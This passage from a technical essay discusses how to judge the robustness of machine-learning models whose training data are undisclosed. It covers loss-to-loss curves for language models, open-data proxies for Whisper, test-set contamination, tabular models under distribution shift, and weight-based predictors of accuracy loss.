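For language models, the measure that corresponds most closely to accuracy is often the *loss*, which is lower when the model gives the actual text a higher probability. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a model's loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on another. They used more than 6,000 saved versions of models and fitted curves of the form

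L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are the losses on collections x and y, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data could reach on them. K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing how text was split into tokens had only a minor effect, and changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings had almost no effect. Llama and Mamba, two very different network designs, followed nearly the same curve when trained on the same text. After training on C4, a collection of web pages, a Llama and a Mamba model of similar size had average losses of 4.78 and 4.75 on five sets of test questions.

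A model's residual mostly reflects its training data. If a model with private data beats a curve fitted to open models, its developer cannot attribute the gap to the design or training method, because different data alone could produce it. As with CLIP, we also cannot tell from the residual whether the model is really robust or is poorly matched to the reference set.

The paper's results include an example with two Llama models of the same size, one trained on C4 and the other on the Pile without its copyrighted parts. The Pile is a mixed collection that includes books and Wikipedia. Neither model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

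| Training data | Loss on C4 | Loss on the Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Average loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.05 | 3.29 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 3.7 | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.68 |

With C4 as the reference, the Pile model looks robust because its loss on the questions is slightly lower despite a much higher reference loss. With the Pile as the reference, the C4 model looks robust because its reference loss is 1.3 higher but its loss on the questions is only 0.1 higher. The two models have nearly equal losses on FineWeb-Edu, as they do on the questions.

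Mayilvahanan and colleagues put FineWeb-Edu on the horizontal axis of their main plots and call the choice arbitrary. That is fair for their question, whether training data move the curve at all, but the choice matters when deciding which training data are better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, the two groups followed the same trend when C4 was on the horizontal axis, but the C4 models looked much better when computer code was. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change reversed which group looked better.

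A baseline may not exist for some tasks. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On others, performance rose and then fell, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. These results are consistent with the regular curves in *LLMs on the Line*, which predict the loss on the right answer. That loss can improve steadily while the model still picks the wrong answer. One Mamba model, for example, followed its curve on a science test without scoring above chance.

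*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) takes a position between the two. It reports that models with the same loss have similar capabilities as long as the mix of training data stays fixed, although the relation can be noisy and need not be monotonic. Even on this more flexible view, a baseline applies only to models with the same training mix, which outsiders do not know for a private model.

### A proxy from open data

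One workaround is to replace the private data with open data of similar origin. *OLMoASR* provides a good candidate for Whisper. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) collected 3 million hours of public internet audio, filtered it to 1 million hours, and published the recordings' identifiers. They then trained models with Whisper's network design.

The second version of their largest model also has an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech. Its average error rate on the other 13 test sets is 13.4%, compared with 12.8% for Whisper and 29.3% for the wav2vec model in OpenAI's comparison. Almost all of Whisper's lead therefore disappears when the other model is also trained on web audio. This supports the claim that Whisper performs about as well as expected for a model of its design trained on that kind of data, but it does not settle whether training on web audio makes models robust in the stricter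 sense.

Radford and colleagues suspected that part of Whisper's robustness came from its decoder, which works like a language model and can use context to guess unclear words. For their open models, Ngo and colleagues trained the same network separately on academic speech collections and on their web audio. At a given LibriSpeech error rate, the web-trained versions did better on recordings of dinner parties and of African American English. The decoder was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain that difference.

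Open data are a poor proxy for undisclosed training data if they come from different sources. *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023) describes OWSM, a model trained on public speech collections because Whisper's data were unavailable. A later OWSM model has a lower error rate than Whisper's medium-sized English model on LibriSpeech (2.4% against 3.1%) but a higher one on Fleurs (9.0% against 5.0%). The OWSM model's training data overlap with many of the usual test sets, which gives it an advantage on those sets that Whisper presumably lacks.

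Researchers could go further than comparing models by building a true proxy reference set. They could hold back some of the OLMoASR recordings, test every model on them and fit a two-reference baseline. Ngo and colleagues used LibriSpeech as their only reference. People would need to transcribe the held-back recordings by hand, because many web transcripts come from speech recognisers. Some recent ones may come from Whisper, in which case its errors would be scored as correct.

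If Whisper's lead disappeared with such a baseline, that would be good evidence that the choice of LibriSpeech had created most of it, although a second reference can also hide a real advantage. If a lead remained, it could be real or could reflect differences between the open recordings and those used to train Whisper.

### Several references and newer recordings

Where no good proxy exists, researchers can repeat the comparison with several reference sets, as in the table for Whisper. If a model leads with every set, its developer can claim that the lead does not depend on any one of them. Whisper does not lead with every set. Researchers should choose the sets before seeing the results and include several kinds of source, because the claim covers only the kinds tested, and ten collections of audiobooks would add little to one.

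Undisclosed training data can also overlap with the reference set. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, traced the sentences in LibriSpeech's development and test recordings to their source books. The Pile, a text dataset used to train language models, contains books covering 6,873 of the 11,126 recordings (62%). It also contains the text of about a third of the English evaluation sentences in Common Voice. Newer speech recognisers that use a language model to write the transcript may therefore be tested on sentences that the language model was trained on.

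To measure the effect of contamination, Tseng and colleagues trained language models with and without the books containing the test sentences, then built speech recognisers on them. The contaminated models assigned the leaked sentences higher probabilities, but error rates changed only slightly and inconsistently. Contamination would make a model look less robust if it improved the reference score, and more robust if it improved scores on the shifted sets.

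Recordings made after a model's training ended avoid both problems if the developer discloses the date and has not updated the model since. They should also contain new sentences, because a new recording of an old book would still have a leaked transcript. Good results on such data are evidence that the model did not memorise the test, but the test may still resemble the training data, since new recordings of meetings, for example, sound much like old ones.

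New test data work best when researchers collect a reference set and a shifted set together. Neither set then contains exact copies of training examples, but the choice of reference set can still favour one group of models.

### Reporting the shifted scores alone

The safest option is to report accuracy on each shifted test set without a baseline. This requires no knowledge of the training distribution, though contamination can still inflate the scores. It supports the claim that one model performs better than another on those data, but not that the better model is more robust, as a study of tabular models shows.

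Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models that make predictions from rows of data, such as whether someone will repay a loan. The shifted data differed in region, income group or mix of outcomes. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

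Models that the study classes as pre-trained on real tables scored highest on shifted data, averaging about 0.79. But their scores fell the most between ordinary and shifted data, by about 0.019 on average, compared with 0.015 for models with mixed pre-training and 0.012 for those pre-trained on synthetic tables. Loza and colleagues conclude that the models pre-trained on real tables did better on shifted data because they scored higher on ordinary data.

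The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The study used only three datasets, has no results for two models on one of them, and measured a simple drop in score, which is not the same as effective robustness. The ordinary test set for loans had 278 rows, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.03, while the models' scores ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74. The comparison by type of training data is also less reliable because the grouping is uncertain. The study places TabFM, a model from Google, in the real-data group but describes it elsewhere as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets.

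### Predicting robustness from the weights

*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious method that needs no test data. It computes statistics from a model's weights alone, such as how evenly each layer's weights spread their strength over different directions, and uses one of these statistics to predict how models rank by the accuracy they lose under shift.

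Across all 116 models tested, which covered text, images, proteins and other data, the best single statistic had a correlation of only 0.245 with the loss of accuracy. Bae and colleagues therefore split the models into 15 groups by network design, type of pre-training and, in some cases, kind of data, and chose the best statistic for each group. The average strength of the correlation rose to 0.824.

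Much of that rise could come from the selection. The groups contain between 5 and 16 models. With five models, a rank correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, occurs by chance 13% of the time, and choosing among several statistics makes such a result more likely. The direction of the correlation also changes between groups, so a high value of the statistic can be a good sign in one group and a bad sign in another. The number of parameters alone gave an average correlation of 0.686 and matched or exceeded the chosen statistic in six groups, including the group of CLIP-like models.

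The method has some support beyond the original groups of models. Bae and colleagues recorded a statistic and the direction they expected before testing new families of models for brain recordings, genomes and proteins, and the direction was right each time. The method might therefore help shortlist similar models before testing. It does not support a claim of effective robustness, because it predicts the drop in accuracy without a baseline for how large that drop should be.

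The method also does not avoid the problem of undisclosed data. It requires access to the weights, which many developers withhold, and knowledge of how the model was trained. Bae and colleagues report that narrow or scarce training data can reverse the relationship between the method's value and the loss of accuracy. An outsider who cannot see the training data may therefore not know whether a high value predicts a small loss or a large one.
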